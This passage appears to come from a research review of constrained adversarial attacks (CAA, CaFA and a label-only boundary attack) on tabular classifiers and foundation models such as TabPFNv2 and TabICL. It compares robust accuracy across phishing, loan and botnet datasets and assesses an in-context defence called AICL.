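| URL | TabPFNv2 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| URL | TabICL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 | 62.7 |
| WIDS | TabPFNv2 | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 18.4 |
| WIDS | TabICL | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 | 7.7 |

The search stage lowers robust accuracy by an average of 22 points on these models, compared with 5 points on the five ordinary neural networks in the same study. When TabICL is used to detect phishing, CAA succeeds on about three-quarters of the rows where CAPGD fails. Tested with CAPGD alone, TabICL would look like one of the safest phishing detectors available.

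These results show why CAPGD is not enough by itself. The study doesn't run MoEvA2 alone on the same models, so it doesn't show how much combining the two attacks helps.

CAPGD may not save much time on foundation models. A full CAA run against one takes about an hour on a GPU, and MoEvA2 accounts for more than 90% of the computation. For TabICL on the phishing data, CAPGD succeeds on only 14% of the rows that the model classifies correctly, so most rows still need MoEvA2.

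The default search is also too short for the phishing data. Raising the number of generations from 50 to 200 more than halves the robust accuracy of both foundation models, while doubling the perturbation limit from 0.5 to 1 makes almost no difference. The longer search finds many more adversarial examples within the original limit, so the search itself seems to hold the attack back. On the loan data, more generations have no meaningful effect.

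### Adversarial examples that CAA missed

The study also tests the rows that CAA produced against one model on the other models. If transferred rows fool a model more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack must have missed some valid adversarial examples.

| Target | Dataset | Direct attack | Transferred rows | Source of transferred rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | URL | 20.2 | 17.5 | RLN |
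| TabICL | LCLD | 10.2 | 8.8 | VIME |
| Random forest | LCLD | 27.5 | 6.5 | VIME |

The random forest result repeats a finding from the CAA paper. The TabICL results are more surprising because CAA had full access to the model, including its gradients, and still did worse than rows designed to fool a much simpler network. The differences are small, but they show that CAA overestimates TabICL's worst-case robust accuracy on the phishing data by at least 2.7 points.

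Trying transferred rows before the slow search could therefore help against foundation models as well as tree-based ones.

### A defence that stops only the first stage

The study's new defence, adversarial in-context learning (AICL), changes the context and leaves the model's weights alone. It works as follows.

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part while the model uses the other four as its context.
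3. Put the changed rows back into the context with their correct labels.
4. Do the same for each of the other parts, then shuffle and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Each attack starts again from the clean rows and stays within a limit of 0.3, so the changes do not accumulate. The attack in step 2 can be CAPGD or the full CAA, and the choice matters a lot. These are the robust accuracies on the phishing data.

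| Model | Defence | Under CAPGD | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | None | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | AICL with CAPGD | 94.7 | 25.9 |
| TabPFNv2 | AICL with CAA | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| TabICL | None | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL | AICL with CAPGD | 95.8 | 31.0 |
| TabICL | AICL with CAA | 97.0 | 75.6 |

Training TabPFNv2's defence with CAPGD raises its robust accuracy under CAA by less than one point, but a developer who tested it only with CAPGD would think that it had almost solved the problem. The same pattern appears on HELOC, a credit dataset that the study adds in an appendix, where the CAPGD version of the defence leaves TabICL with 66.5% robust accuracy under CAPGD, equal to its clean accuracy, but only 10.8% under CAA. These results are some of the best evidence for testing defences with a second, different kind of attack.

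Using CAA in the defence helps much more, raising TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.0% to 41.2%. Ordinary adversarial training of the model's weights reaches only 12.0%. The study claims that AICL does better than adversarial training of the weights in every case, but in its own results for TabPFNv2 on the phishing data, training the weights with a gradient attack gives 31.8%, compared with 25.9% for AICL with CAPGD.

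The 69.4% and 75.6% figures are probably too high, because the defence prepares the model for the same attack used to test it. Longer searches sharply lowered robust accuracy on the phishing data, but they were run on the undefended foundation models, not the hardened ones.

### How independent the evidence is

The CAA paper's three authors also co-wrote TabularBench and the foundation-model study. The foundation-model study reuses TabularBench's neural networks and constraints, so a mistake in either would carry over. No separate team seems to have published a replication of CAA's main comparisons.

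The foundation-model study shows that CAA's results are repeatable. It reruns CAA on the five ordinary architectures and three of the original datasets, and all 15 robust accuracies are within 2.4 points of those in the CAA paper. CAPGD's results vary more. For TabTransformer on the loan data, robust accuracy under CAPGD is 36.9%, compared with 27.1% in the CAA paper. The search stage compensates, and robust accuracy under the full CAA is 5.6%, down from 7.9%. Results for tree-based models are less stable. On the phishing data, XGBoost has the same clean accuracy in both papers, but its robust accuracy under a direct attack falls from 27.3% to 16.3%, which the study does not explain.

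Comparisons of CAA with newer attacks are harder to find. CaFA, which Ben-Tov and colleagues published in 2024, runs a gradient attack and then moves the result to a nearby row that satisfies constraints mined from the data. The foundation-model study describes CaFA as a relevant alternative but leaves it out because CaFA's mining tool can't handle the number of constraints in these datasets.

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers on such attacks. The three CAA authors contributed to this review. It divides attack methods into gradient-based, gradient-free and learning-based. CAPGD is gradient-based, while MoEvA2 is gradient-free and classed as a "meta-heuristic", a search inspired by natural processes. CAA therefore spans two groups, but it isn't a hybrid attack in the review's sense, which means combining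 queries to the target model with examples transferred from another model.

The review also sets out eight practical criteria. CAA addresses one of them, feasibility, by enforcing the domain constraints. It is weaker on another, preserving a row's meaning, because distances such as L2 measure only how close the numbers are, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out. For example, changing an applicant from employed to unemployed alters only one feature, but it could make rejecting the loan the right decision.

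*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group, cites CAA as earlier work and proposes an attack that needs only the model's predicted label. The attack makes increasingly large random changes, favouring influential features, until the label flips. It then finds the boundary by repeatedly testing points between the last unsuccessful row and the first successful one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the label stays wrong.

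Kazoom and colleagues report success rates above 90% with few queries per row. Those rates are not directly comparable with CAA's, because their attack weights each feature's change by its influence on the prediction instead of using plain L2 distance. Their attack may also do poorly on data whose features must satisfy equations, such as the packet totals in the botnet data, because changing one feature at a time breaks the equations unless a repair step adjusts another. It would still be worth trying against STG on the botnet data, in case CAA fails there only because STG's scores are too extreme to guide a search.
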